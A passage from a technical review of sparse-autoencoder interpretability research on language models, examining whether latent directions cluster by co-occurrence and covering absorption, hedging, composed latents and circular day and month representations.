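where B is the covariance between the averages of the relations and C is the covariance within each relation. Word length varies a lot among pairs of countries and capitals, so it adds much to the denominator and little to the numerator. Keeping only the few directions with the highest ratios leaves it out. After this step the differences formed much tighter clusters, and the parallelograms and trapezoids became visible. The relations were easier to separate in layer 12 than in layer 0.

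This result is weaker than it looks, because LDA uses the labels. If there are fewer word pairs than dimensions, LDA can usually find directions along which every relation shrinks to a point, even when the labels are meaningless. A test on word pairs left out of the fit would settle the matter, but Li and colleagues report none. They also show the improvement only for activation vectors, not for the latent directions they first searched. Their 2024 version concluded that the shapes "get revealed" once the distractors are gone, which the 2025 version softened to "may be revealed".

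### Groups of latents that are active in the same texts

The test of clustering itself compares two ways of grouping the latents, one based on when they are active and the other on where they point:

1. Li and colleagues ran 50,000 documents from the Pile through the model in blocks of 256 tokens, with at most four blocks per document. For each block they recorded which latents in layer 12 had an activation above 1. The dictionary has about 41 active latents on an average token.
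2. For every pair of latents, they computed a co-occurrence score from the number of blocks in which both, one or neither were active.
3. They divided the latents into groups by spectral clustering. This method treats the latents as points joined by links, with the score as the strength of each link, and looks for a division that cuts as little strength as possible. They call the resulting groups lobes.
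4. They repeated the clustering with cosine similarities in place of the co-occurrence scores.
5. They compared the two groupings by their adjusted mutual information, which is 1 if the groupings are identical and averages 0 if they agree only by chance.

As a second test, they trained a logistic regression classifier on 80% of the latents to predict a latent's lobe from its direction, and tested it on the rest.

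The researchers tried five co-occurrence scores. The best match with the geometry came from the phi coefficient, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient for two yes-or-no variables. If two latents are active in shares p and q of the blocks, and both are active in a share s, then

φ = (s − pq) / √(p(1 − p)q(1 − q))

Since pq is the share expected by chance, φ is 0 for unrelated latents, however common they are. The simple matching coefficient, another of the five, is the share of blocks in which both latents are active or both are inactive. It is 0.82 for two unrelated latents that are each active in 10% of blocks, which may be partly why φ did better.

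Two lobes divided the dictionary into roughly equal parts, one active mainly on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. Adding a third mostly split the prose lobe into one for chat messages and parliamentary debates and one for scientific papers. The code and mathematics lobe appeared with all five scores.

To check these results against chance, Li and colleagues shuffled the labels of the groups made from cosines and measured the agreement again. For the classifier, they replaced the latents' directions with random ones. Agreement was 954 standard deviations higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, and the classifier's accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher with the real directions than with random ones.

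### How strong the agreement is

The result is 954 standard deviations from chance, but that number depends heavily on how many latents there are. Li and colleagues do not print the underlying scores. The axes of their charts suggest an adjusted mutual information of at most about 0.2 at any number of clusters, and an accuracy of at most about 0.8 in the comparison with random directions.

We can estimate the agreement for two lobes. If 16,384 latents are split into two equal halves, shuffling the labels gives an adjusted mutual information with a standard deviation of about 0.00006, so 954 standard deviations is about 0.06. The researchers do not state how many lobes they used for this comparison, but 0.06 fits the scale of their chart. Two groupings with that score would agree on about 64% of the latents, compared with 50% by chance. The link between co-occurrence and direction is therefore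 certainly real but modest at this scale.

The classifier did better, probably because it uses the labels to find the direction that separates the lobes. Clustering the cosines finds only the most prominent division in the geometry, which may not be the one between code and prose.

High accuracy doesn't require the latents in a lobe to lie close together. Suppose each latent for code has a component of +0.02 along one axis, each latent for prose has −0.02, and the directions are otherwise random. The component is no larger than the spread of cosines between random directions, but a classifier trained on about 13,000 latents can find the axis and assign roughly 80% of the remaining latents to the correct lobe. Two latents in the same lobe would have an average cosine of 0.0004, which is too small to distinguish the dictionary from a random one by looking at individual pairs.

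In the paper's appendix, Li and colleagues tested more directly whether close latents are related. They found each latent's nearest neighbours by cosine similarity and computed phi for each pair. The closer neighbours had higher phi values than randomly chosen latents, and the effect was clearer in layer 12 than in layer 0. This suggests local groups much smaller than lobes of several thousand latents.

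Two latents can be active in the same 256-token block without ever being active on the same token, like the features for "Monday" and "Tuesday", which limits what we can infer about interference from any of these scores. The lobes show that latents for the same kinds of text tend to point in related directions, but not that the overlap is constructive.

### The shape of the whole dictionary

Li and colleagues also treated the latents' directions as a cloud of points and measured how far it extends along each of its principal components. The variance along a component is an eigenvalue of the cloud's covariance matrix. If the directions were random, with no preferred orientation, the eigenvalues would be nearly equal. In Gemma-2-2b they fell roughly as a power law, with the k-th eigenvalue proportional to k raised to a negative power. The researchers fitted the exponent to the 100 largest eigenvalues:

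| Layer | Exponent | 100th eigenvalue relative to the first |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.24 | 0.33 |
| 12 | −0.47 | 0.11 |
| 24 | −0.25 | 0.32 |

The last column follows from the exponent. For the same number of random directions, the ratio would be about 0.9. The researchers suggest that middle layers may compress information into fewer components, perhaps to represent more abstract properties.

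A stretched cloud need not contain clusters. The researchers compare it to a cucumber, which is longer in one direction than in the others but has no separate groups. Stretching alone raises the typical size of the cosines, as it did for the directions of map intersections described at the start. But it cannot explain the agreement with co-occurrence, because shuffling the labels leaves the shape of the cloud unchanged.

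Some of the stretching may come from the autoencoder. *Into the Rabbit Hull* reports a similarly uneven dictionary for DINOv2, a vision model, and suggests a possible explanation. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, and an SAE trained to reduce squared error may assign more latents to the directions with the most variance. The dictionary could then exaggerate unevenness the network already has. This would fit Li and colleagues' finding that the eigenvalues in Gemma fell much more slowly for the activations than for the latents.

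Li and colleagues also found that a latent's position in the cloud varied with how often it was active. The third that were active least often lay further towards the components along which activations vary most. Prieto and colleagues found something similar for rare words in their network.

To measure clustering apart from stretching, Li and colleagues used entropy, which is lower when points are concentrated in a few places. They first reduced the cloud to its 100 largest principal components. A bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud has the highest entropy possible for a given covariance, so they defined

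clustering entropy = entropy of a Gaussian cloud with the same covariance − entropy of the actual cloud

and estimated the second term from each point's distance to its k-th nearest neighbour. On this definition, a higher value means more clustering.

The clustering entropy result is hard to use and less reliable than the power law, because the paper describes it in two incompatible ways. The paper reports that the latents are strongly clustered in the middle layers, but also that the clustering entropy is reduced there, which would mean less clustering. The printed formula for the Gaussian cloud also lacks a factor of ½ before the sum of the log eigenvalues. If the code had the same error, it would distort the comparison between layers, since their eigenvalues differ.

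### Groups whose members are far apart

These tests rule out random placement of feature directions, but the polytope account doesn't predict random placement. In the hexagon that Elhage and colleagues found, the two features in each correlated pair are always neighbours. If the six features were placed at random on the hexagon's corners, all three pairs would be neighbours in only 2 of 15 arrangements. A network with hundreds of such hexagons would therefore score far above a shuffled baseline, even though every feature would be a vertex of a regular polygon.

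Groups that are easy to detect can still be very loose. For example, two groups of 100 directions might have a mean cosine of 0.3 within each group and 0 between them, in a space where chance cosines have a standard deviation of 0.02. A cosine of 0.3 is 15 standard deviations from zero, so a table of cosines sorted by group would show two clear blocks, and a clustering algorithm would assign every direction correctly.

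Yet two directions with a cosine of 0.3 are 73° apart. The simplest way to build such a group is

wᵢ = √0.3 c + √0.7 uᵢ

where c is a direction that the whole group shares and the uᵢ are at right angles to c and to one another. Only 30% of each direction's squared length is common to the group. The difference between two members has length 1.18, compared with 1.41 for perpendicular directions and 0 for merged ones, so a later layer could easily tell them apart.

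The private parts uᵢ can form a polytope. If they come in 50 opposite pairs, each direction has a cosine of −0.4 with its partner and 0.3 with the other 98 members, so the mean within the group drops only from 0.30 to 0.29. A study that reports only the mean would find the same cluster in both cases and miss the opposite pairs. To find them, the study would have to subtract the group's average direction from each member and compute the cosines between the remainders.

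The choice of baseline also matters for claims about polytopes. Park and colleagues reported right angles and polytopes for categories. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues challenged these findings in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* by showing that random data can give similar results.

### Whether the network or the autoencoder made the groups

The shuffled baselines change the labels or the directions after the SAE has been trained, so they cannot separate closeness that the network created from closeness that the SAE added. An SAE can link the two groupings on its own in at least one way. Latents with similar directions tend to have similar encoder vectors, so an activation vector that turns one on comes closer to turning on the other. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) makes the more general point that each type of SAE has built-in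 assumptions about how concepts are encoded, which affect what it can detect.

*Into the Rabbit Hull* raises the possibility that the link follows from reconstruction itself. For an input on which latent i has activation zᵢ and direction dᵢ, the squared length of the reconstruction is

‖Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ‖² = Σᵢ zᵢ² + Σᵢ Σⱼ zᵢzⱼ (dᵢ · dⱼ), with j different from i

The identity does not force latents that are active together to have similar directions, though it might produce a positive correlation between co-activation and cosine similarity in any dictionary that reconstructs well. The left side cannot be negative, so the product of co-activation and cosine similarity has a positive total over all inputs. But that total includes each latent paired with itself, the first sum on the right, which is positive even if all the directions are perpendicular.

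*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) states in a proposition that, even when reconstruction is exact, the similarity of two latents' directions and the similarity of their activations can vary independently. A link between the two is therefore a finding about a particular dictionary and network rather than a mathematical necessity. Li and colleagues leave the origin of the structure to further work.

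### What later measurements found

Later studies agree more on whether related latents can be close than on whether co-occurrence explains the closeness. *A Universal Vibe?* (March 2026) compared latents for informal language that are active across several languages with 1,000 random latents. The random latents had a mean cosine of 0.0007 in layer 9 and 0.0014 in layer 20. The latents for informal language were clearly closer to one another, especially in layer 20, which supports the existence of small groups of related latents. The low mean for the random latents is less informative because positive and negative cosines cancel, so a dictionary with many close pairs and many opposite pairs could also have a mean near zero.

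*Into the Rabbit Hull* (October 2025) analysed a dictionary of 32,000 latents for DINOv2, in 768 dimensions, and compared the cosines between latents with those of random directions and of a nearly optimal even spread. The dictionary started out random, and training moved it away from the even spread. It ended with more high cosines than either baseline and a small number of almost exactly opposite pairs, such as latents for white and black shirts.

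The opposite pairs look like the antipodal pairs of the polytope account, but each pair seems to be the two ends of one scale, an interpretation that was not needed for the toy networks. This complicates any clustering based on cosines, which would treat the latents for a white shirt and a black shirt as the least related in the dictionary.

Co-occurrence explained little of the arrangement in DINOv2. Across pairs of latents, the correlation between co-activation and cosine similarity was 0.28, so one accounts for about 8% of the variance in the other. On a map of the dictionary, links between the latents most often active together ran in all directions instead of staying within neighbourhoods. Usefulness for a task predicted closeness better. The 100 latents that mattered most for classifying images were closer to one another than random latents were, and the same held for finding the outlines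 of objects and for estimating depth. This fits the suspicion of Bricken and colleagues that shared effects are the more important cause of clustering. The comparison with Gemma is loose, however, because DINOv2 processes images instead of text and because the DINOv2 SAE builds every direction as an average of real activation vectors, which restricts where the directions can lie.

*Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) reports a much higher correlation between co-occurrence and geometry, 0.907, across the 14,535 pairs of 171 emotion vectors in a Gemma model. These vectors are not latents, so no SAE could have pushed them together. But the study measured how active an emotion was by projecting the model's activations onto that emotion's vector, and two vectors that point in similar directions will give similar projections on almost any text.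 If the activations varied equally in every direction, the correlation between two projections would exactly equal the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The method would therefore give a correlation close to 0.907 even without any special link between co-occurrence and geometry.

The clearest contrary result for a language model comes from *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, April 2026). They took the three latents most useful for reconstructing each of three concepts (colours, days of the week and temperature) in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, and tried to recover the three groups using five measures of similarity. Cosine similarity between directions failed, as did the correlation between activation strengths.

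Two measures based on joint activity worked best. One was the probability that a latent is active given that another is. The other came from an Ising model, a statistical model from physics, which estimates how strongly two latents are linked after accounting for the rest of the dictionary and each latent's own frequency. The links can be negative, which is useful when latents belong together because they are never active at once, as latents for different days may. Bhalla and colleagues argue that latents for one concept need not point in similar directions. For example, three latents can span a three-dimensional space while at right angles to each other.

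The result comes from only nine latents and doesn't contradict the lobes. Li and colleagues asked whether thousands of latents for code and mathematics differ on average from thousands for prose, while Bhalla and colleagues asked whether cosines can identify the few latents that together represent a single concept. A weak tendency can be statistically clear across thousands of latents and still be too weak to sort nine of them.

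Whether related latents appear to form a cluster can also depend on the dictionary. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) picked the latents that best detect words starting with "a" followed by a particular letter, such as "ac" or "ad", and measured the cosines between their 22 directions. In a dictionary with 32,768 latents, the median cosine was 0.144, well above what chance would give in a space of a few thousand dimensions. In one with 131,072 latents, it was 0.008, so the directions were typically almost at right angles. The larger dictionary also allowed twice as many latents to be active at once, so its size may not be the only cause of the difference.

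## Dictionaries tested on known features: clusters the tool can create or hide

Nobody has a list of Gemma's or DINOv2's features to compare with the dictionaries learned from those models. Researchers can make that comparison only when they build the activation vectors from features they have chosen. In such experiments, sparse autoencoders have learned similar latents even though the features were at right angles. Some evidence suggests, but does not prove, that sparse autoencoders can also hide the opposite pairs that the polytope account predicts.

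### Latents for common combinations

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*, argued that the sparsity penalty can produce clusters. Suppose features a and b are at right angles and often active together, both with value 1. Two separate latents then add 2 to the penalized total, while a single latent with a direction of length 1 along a + b reconstructs the same vector with an activation of √2, about 1.41. A latent that stands for a combination of features in this way is called a composed latent.

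In Till's example, an SAE has three latents for three features: a and b, which are common, and c, which is rare. The SAE can use one latent per feature, or it can leave out c and have latents for a alone, b alone and both together. The latent for a alone can stay inactive when b is active if its encoder subtracts b. With a penalty weight of 0.1, leaving out c lowers the total loss once a and b occur together roughly 15 times as often as c. A larger dictionary would have room for c, but Till expects that an SAE may use the extra latents for more combinations, such as a and b in different proportions.

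Composed latents form clusters even if all the features are at right angles. The latents for a + b and a + c share one of two parts, so their cosine is 0.5. Till applied this reasoning to the many latents for "the" that Bricken and colleagues had found. Suppose the network has perpendicular features for "the", mathematical prose, topology and algebra. A small dictionary might have one latent for "the" in mathematical prose, while a larger one might have separate latents that add topology or algebra to that combination. Those two latents share two of three parts, so their cosine is 0.67, and each has a cosine of 0.82 with the broader latent. The group appears to split and tighten as the dictionary grows, even though the features stay at right angles.

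With 100 word features and 100 subject features, all perpendicular, there are 10,000 possible latents for a word in a subject. Each has a cosine of 0.5 with the 198 others that share its word or subject, while the cosine between two random directions in the space might be around 0.02.

In March 2024, other researchers tested the argument on a network with two dimensions and two pairs of features. Every input contained one feature from each pair. The network stored the features in each pair as opposite directions, with the two pairs at right angles. Most SAEs trained on its activations learned the diagonals, which combine a feature from one pair with a feature from the other.

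When the features' values vary independently between 0 and 1, the SAE's penalty on total activation favors the diagonals. Latents along the diagonals have an average total activation of 0.94, compared with 1 for latents along the original directions. If the two values are always equal, the activation vectors lie only on the diagonals, so the SAE's training data contains no evidence of the original directions. Readers of the experiment objected that the diagonals were a correct description of the data in that case. When three quarters of the inputs contained only one feature, more SAEs found the original directions, but still not reliably. The original directions then have the lower penalty (0.63 against 0.77), so the remaining failures came from the training process rather than the objective.

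The composed latents in this experiment did not form a cluster. Two diagonals that share a feature were at right angles, because their other parts pointed in opposite directions and cancelled the overlap. Latents that share a part therefore have high cosine similarity only if their remaining parts do not oppose each other.

Extra latents can also help an SAE when there are no combinations to represent. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions, so the correct number of features was two. For penalty weights up to about 7, a randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower sum of error and penalty than the best dictionary of two. The number of latents in a group is therefore weak evidence about the number of features.

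### Absorption: a general latent with gaps

Some features are active only when a more general one is. For example, a feature for the word "short" implies a feature for "starts with S". *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) found that in such cases SAEs often include the general feature's direction in the specific latent, and the general latent then stops responding on those inputs. The paper calls this feature absorption.

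To see why this lowers the loss, let the general feature have direction w₁ and the specific one w₂, at right angles and both of length 1. A number δ between 0 and 1 sets the degree of absorption:

| | Encoder | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General latent | w₁ − δw₂ | w₁ |
| Specific latent | w₂ | w₂ + δw₁ |

When both features are active with value 1, the general latent has activation 1 − δ and the specific latent has activation 1. The reconstruction is

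(1 − δ)w₁ + (w₂ + δw₁) = w₁ + w₂

which is correct for every δ. The total activation is 2 − δ, so more absorption means a smaller penalty at no cost in accuracy. At δ = 1 the general latent is silent whenever the specific feature is active.

This calculation compares solutions within one family, so, as Shi and colleagues point out, it does not prove that the best possible dictionary absorbs features. It also allows the specific latent's direction to have a length greater than 1. With the usual fixed length, the total falls from 2 to 1.41, as it does for any composed latent. But Chanin and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained an SAE with four latents on four perpendicular features, one of which implied another. When the specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, absorption was partial, and the general latent's activation dropped to 0.67 on inputs with both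 features.

Absorption distorts both of the quantities that Li and colleagues compared in Gemma. In the four-feature experiment, the general feature was active on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. The features have a cosine of 0 and a phi coefficient of 0.40. After full absorption, the latents have a cosine of 0.71, but they are never active together, so their phi is −0.11. The dictionary would make two perpendicular, correlated features look like two similar, anticorrelated ones. (Scores based on blocks of 256 tokens would hide some of this, since both latents can be active in the same block.)

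Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model by prompting Gemma-2-2B to name the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a classifier applied directly to activation vectors, and searched the Gemma Scope dictionaries for latents that detected the same letter. One latent in layer 3 seemed to represent "starts with S" and classified words fairly well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.81. But it did not activate on "short", although the probe and the model both identified that word's first letter correctly. A latent for the word "short" activated instead.

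The researchers then tested whether this second latent supplied the missing letter. Setting it to zero lowered the correct letter's score, relative to the average of the others, by more than 6, while no other latent had an effect above 0.5. After they removed the probe's direction from the latent, setting it to zero no longer had a significant effect. The model was therefore using the part of the "short" latent that pointed towards "starts with S".

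They defined the absorption rate as the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly. Shi and colleagues put the highest average rates at about 0.35. Rates were higher in larger dictionaries and in those with fewer active latents. Absorption also appeared in SAEs for small Llama and Qwen models.

These rates depend on thresholds that the researchers chose by inspection. One threshold requires a cosine above 0.025 between the absorbing latent and the probe. About one random direction in nine would pass it in 2,304 dimensions, so most of the evidence comes from the latent's effect on the output. The rates may also be too low, because the method counts only cases in which one latent clearly dominates and the general latent is completely inactive. The method covers one task and stops working after layer 17, because the model has by then moved the information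 about the letter to another position in the text.

Absorption of this kind would add very little to the cosines between latents. The "short" latent had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe, but its activation was about five times that of the general latent, which compensated for the small cosine. Two latents that shared only one component of this size would have a cosine of 0.014, below the typical chance value. They would need about 20 such components to reach a cosine of 0.3. The toy value of 0.71 shows that absorption can produce large cosines, but the one measured case suggests that first letters alone do not explain the clusters.

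### Hedging: one latent for two features

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) showed that an SAE with fewer latents than features mixes correlated features together, even without a sparsity penalty. The paper calls this hedging because the latent reconstructs two features imperfectly instead of one perfectly.

Take a single latent and two perpendicular features, a and b. Feature a is active on 30% of inputs, and b is active on half of those and nowhere else. Both have the value 1 when active. If the encoder and the latent share one direction v of length 1, and there is no bias, the reconstruction of an activation vector h is (v · h)v. The squared error is then ‖h‖² − (v · h)²:

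| Direction of the latent | Error when a is active alone | Error when both are active | Average over all inputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Along a | 0 | 1 | 0.150 |
| 32° from a, towards b | 0.28 | 0.11 | 0.057 |
| 45°, halfway between | 0.50 | 0 | 0.075 |

The best angle θ satisfies tan 2θ = 2 × 0.15 / (0.30 − 0.15) = 2, which gives 31.7°. The latent represents neither feature exactly, but its average error is less than half that of a latent that represents only feature a.

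The same formula predicts the result of one experiment, in which Chanin and colleagues made a active on 25% of inputs and b on a fifth of those. It predicts that the latent's cosine with b will be 0.24 times its cosine with a, and the ratio for their trained latent was about a quarter. Raising the sparsity penalty did not help, because b is active only when a is, so mixing it in does not make the latent active more often.

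Other correlations gave other mixtures:

- **Independent features.** The latent represented a correctly, but the SAE's constant vector picked up part of b.
- **Positive correlation without a hierarchy.** The latent mixed in some of b when the sparsity penalty was weak, but not when it was strong enough.
- **Negative correlation.** The latent mixed in a negative amount of b, and a stronger penalty made no difference.

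The mixtures can make the angle between two latents smaller or larger. Two latents for perpendicular features have a cosine of 0.28 if both tilt 32° towards the same missing feature, and −0.28 if one tilts towards it and the other away from it. The negative cosine would look like features spreading out.

Hedging also changes an earlier step in the argument for tight clusters. When features are active one at a time, a single latent can summarize a group well only if their directions are similar. For two perpendicular directions, it captures 50% of the squared length. In the worked example it captures 87%, because b is never active without a. A group that a small dictionary reconstructs well may therefore contain correlated features at right angles.

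To measure hedging in Gemma-2-2b, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained dictionary and continued training it alongside an unchanged copy. If the old latents had been hedging, they should lose the parts that the new latents represent. The researchers measured how far the old directions shifted within the space spanned by the new ones and subtracted the shift expected for random directions. The effect was much larger in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but it did not reach zero even at 65,536.

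In one case, they added a single latent to a dictionary of 8,192, and it activated on links to style sheets in web pages. The existing latent that changed most along the new direction responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in these and other links.

Hedging is worse in small dictionaries and absorption is worse in large ones, so changing a dictionary's size reduces one error but worsens the other.

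### Merging in the dictionary and collapse in the network

Hedging in the dictionary and collapse in the network can both leave a researcher with one latent for two features. After collapse, the activation vector no longer distinguishes the two features, so no decoder or later layer can separate them.

When a dictionary merges two features, the activation vector still contains both. In the hedging example, the dot product of h with b's direction is 1 if b is active and 0 otherwise, even though the dictionary has no latent for b. The part that the latent misses stays in the reconstruction error, the difference between the activation vector and the SAE's output. Later layers don't depend on the SAE, so they can still use that part.

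A linear probe on the raw activations can help tell these cases apart, because it can find b after a dictionary merge but cannot separate b from a after a collapse. But in a language model, a probe for b may succeed by detecting another feature that usually occurs with b.

The distinction also affects how researchers should score toy experiments. If they train a network on known features and then train an SAE on its activations, a merged latent may accurately describe what the network did. Shi and colleagues warn that such a dictionary can differ from the original list of features and still describe the model correctly. Chanin and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing the activations directly as sums of perpendicular feature directions, so any merging had to come from the SAE.

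### What good scores leave open

A dictionary that does well on standard evaluations could still have the wrong angles between its directions. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) restricted what an SAE could learn from a real model's activations. One version froze the latents' directions at their random starting values, another froze the encoder, and a third kept each direction's cosine similarity with its starting direction at 0.8 or higher. The rest of each SAE trained as usual.

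The restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, which tests whether a language model can predict when a latent is active from a description of it. A fully trained dictionary scored 0.90. The restricted dictionaries scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for the fully trained one, when a classifier had to detect a concept from a single latent, and 0.73 compared with 0.72 on a test of editing facts.

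The version with frozen directions is the most informative about geometry. Its directions are random, so the cosines between them contain no clusters by meaning, yet people or language models can still describe its latents. Good descriptions of individual latents are therefore not evidence that the angles between them are right.

The comparison is limited because the frozen-direction version still learned its encoder and biases from the data. The fully trained dictionaries also did better when the classifier could use five latents, by between 3.0% and 7.9% of their score. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues tried to control how GPT-2 small works out which of two people a sentence refers to. A dictionary with frozen directions worked markedly less well for this than trained ones, so learned directions matter for some interventions.

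A second check concerns opposite pairs, the most common shape in the toy networks. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (a single-author study from July 2026) trained SAEs with 128 latents on a toy network that represented 22 features in eight dimensions. In the better SAE, every feature had a latent with an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 to its direction. But when the study presented each feature alone, the matched latents for two features were never active.

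Both features belonged to pairs that pointed in opposite directions. In one pair, features 1 and 8, the same latent was the best match for both by absolute cosine. It was active on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8, because the encoder passes only positive values. Its cosine with feature 8 was -0.9997. A worse SAE had three more such cases.

If a dictionary has only one latent for such a pair, its table of cosines has no −1 for that pair, so the clearest sign of the polytope account is missing. The audit does not quite show that this happened, because the SAE needs something other than an opposite-pointing latent to reconstruct feature 8, and the matching method would miss a correctly oriented latent with a slightly lower absolute cosine. The study also covers only five pairs, from one run of a toy network. Still, it is a reason not to assume that few opposite latents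 in a dictionary mean few opposite features in the model.

### The case for the clusters

Those who trust the clusters have good replies to these experiments. Prieto and colleagues found clusters of related words in networks whose features they knew, without using an SAE, so networks can produce the pattern themselves. A latent for a combination may also represent a real feature. Bricken and colleagues argued that a language model could use a feature for "the" in physics to make physics nouns more likely as the next word.

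The failures in toy models also require particular conditions. When Chanin and colleagues gave the SAE as many latents as there were features, it learned the correct directions even when the features were positively or negatively correlated, although hierarchies among features still caused absorption. This suggests correlation alone need not create false clusters if the dictionary is large enough, but nobody knows how large that is for a language model.

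Similarity between latents does not show that the SAE, rather than the network, is its source. Shi and colleagues describe a second SAE that Leask and colleagues trained on the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 dictionary. It explained 55% of their variance using about four of its own latents for each direction. In an example from this line of work quoted by Chanin and colleagues, a latent for Einstein broke down into parts such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". Latents that the first SAE composed from several features would break down this way, but so would real features that share a component, and the second SAE can't distinguish the two cases.

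### Separating the two causes

Till proposed penalizing cosine similarity between latents. If the network's features are close to perpendicular, he argued, the penalty should reduce accuracy only slightly and should free latents for features the SAE had missed. A commenter on Till's essay tried a version of the penalty with 8,192 latents for the outputs of a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, while the number of active latents rose from about 17 to 18.

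That fits Till's view but does not establish it, because the penalty can also break up a real cluster. If a group of features shares a common component, an SAE can use one latent for that component and perpendicular latents for the rest of each feature. The penalty also does not always reveal composed latents. It did not help in the experiment with two pairs of features, where the diagonals were at the same angles to one another as the original directions.

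Comparing dictionaries with different faults is more informative. Matryoshka SAEs, for example, train nested sets of latents, each of which must reconstruct the activations on its own. This reduces absorption, but Chanin and colleagues show that the smaller sets hedge more. A high cosine that appears in both standard and Matryoshka dictionaries, over a wide range of sizes, would be hard to attribute to either absorption or hedging.

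Comparing dictionaries trained with different random seeds is a weaker test. According to Shi and colleagues, Leask and colleagues trained two dictionaries of 3,072 latents each, and 94% of the latents in one had a counterpart in the other with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This agreement rules out accidents of a single run, but if the sparsity penalty rewards composed latents, they should appear with every seed.

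Raw activations avoid the dictionary altogether. To test "the" in physics, a researcher could average the activation vectors for four kinds of token and compute

("the" in physics) − ("the" elsewhere) − (other words in physics) + (other words elsewhere)

If the network has only separate features for "the" and for physics, and each has the same average strength wherever it is active, this difference is zero. A feature for the combination would add its own direction to the difference. Variation in feature strength, or the rescaling that language models apply between layers, could also make the difference nonzero, so the result would need to be compared with results for word and subject pairs that are unlikely to have their own feature.

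Interventions can then show whether the model uses what remains. In the experiment on "short", removing one direction from the latent showed which part of it affected the spelling. The equivalent for "the" in physics would be to remove the components along "the" and physics and check whether the rest still raises the scores of physics nouns. If it does, that would support a separate feature, and if not, that would point to a latent composed of the two. Makelov and colleagues had seen an SAE split one property of GPT-2's inputs among at least ten latents, and Shi and colleagues found no study that established whether those latents had distinct causal roles.

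## Days, months and categories: ordered shapes inside groups

In several language models, the days of the week lie on a circle in calendar order. A high average cosine within a group does not show this kind of arrangement. The order is visible in raw activation vectors, so it cannot be an artefact of a sparse autoencoder. Neither packing nor grouping by topic would be enough to produce it.

### Finding the circles

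In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for features that need more than one dimension. The value of such a feature is a point in a plane or a larger subspace, instead of a number along one direction. They call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift of the axes splits it into two independent parts or into two parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude might fail this test because they could vary independently. Dog breeds would fail if each breed had its own direction. A circle passes because knowing one coordinate of a point on it leaves at most two possible values for the other.

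The search relied on the sparsity penalty. A few latents could serve as coordinates for a circle, but several of them would then be active at once. The researchers expected an SAE to use many latents spread around the circle instead, each active for a small part of it. Neighbouring latents would have similar directions, so the researchers could find the circle in three steps:

1. Group the latents by cosine similarity, either by linking every pair above a threshold or by spectral clustering.
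2. Take each input that activates a latent in the group and rebuild its activation vector from that group's latents alone.
3. Apply PCA to the rebuilt vectors and look for shapes.

A group of linked latents can include latents that point in very different directions. If 20 latents are evenly spaced around a circle, neighbours have a cosine of 0.95 and opposite latents have a cosine of −1, but a chain of neighbours connects them all.

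In layer 7 of GPT-2 small (2019), the method found ordered circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. In the larger Mistral 7B (2023), it found circles for the days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured how strongly the feature was active, and the radius changed with that strength, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

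Seven points can go around a circle in 360 orders and twelve points in almost 20 million, counting rotations and mirror images as the same. Random placement is therefore a poor explanation for the calendar order.

Such clear shapes were rare. Engels and colleagues divided the GPT-2 latents into 1,000 groups and plotted the 500 with the highest average cosine, most of which had no obvious structure. Among about 2,000 groups for Mistral, only the days and months were clearly interesting. They also scored the GPT-2 groups automatically for irreducibility, and the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th. They do not know why they found so few shapes. They may have failed to interpret other high-scoring groups, missed shapes with more than two dimensions, or used too weak a clustering method, or few such shapes may exist.

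The team also tried grouping latents by how often they were active together, but the results were less interesting. Bhalla and colleagues later found the reverse in Llama-3.1-8B. The two studies used different models and dictionaries, but the number of latents may matter too, since the three latents per concept in Bhalla and colleagues' study may be too few to form a chain of close neighbours around a shape.

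### Whether the model uses the circle

To find out whether models use these circles, Engels and colleagues gave them prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". The numbers of correct answers were:

| Model | Days (of 49) | Months (of 144) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would give 7 and 12, so GPT-2 cannot do the arithmetic even though it has the circles. Skill at this task therefore cannot explain why the circles formed.

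For the two larger models, the researchers took activation vectors at the day's token, kept their five largest principal components, and trained a linear map from these to positions on a circle. They then changed the position on the circle to that of a different day and replaced the rest of the activation vector with its average over all prompts. If later layers use the circle to determine the day, the answer should change as though the prompt had contained the other day. In early layers, this worked almost as well as copying the entire activation vector from a prompt containing that day.

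The plane found through the SAE also worked. In layer 8 of Mistral, it put the new answer's token score above the original answer's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the trained map. When the researchers applied both to layer 6 without retraining, the SAE plane still produced a difference of 2.32, while the map had almost no effect.

The trained map is weak evidence for the circle itself, because training supplies the order of the days. If the seven days were equally far apart and had no order, they would span six dimensions, and some plane would show them as a regular heptagon in any chosen order. Five principal components would contain most of those six dimensions. The ordered circle also appeared in the two largest principal components at many layers, which is better evidence because PCA uses no labels.

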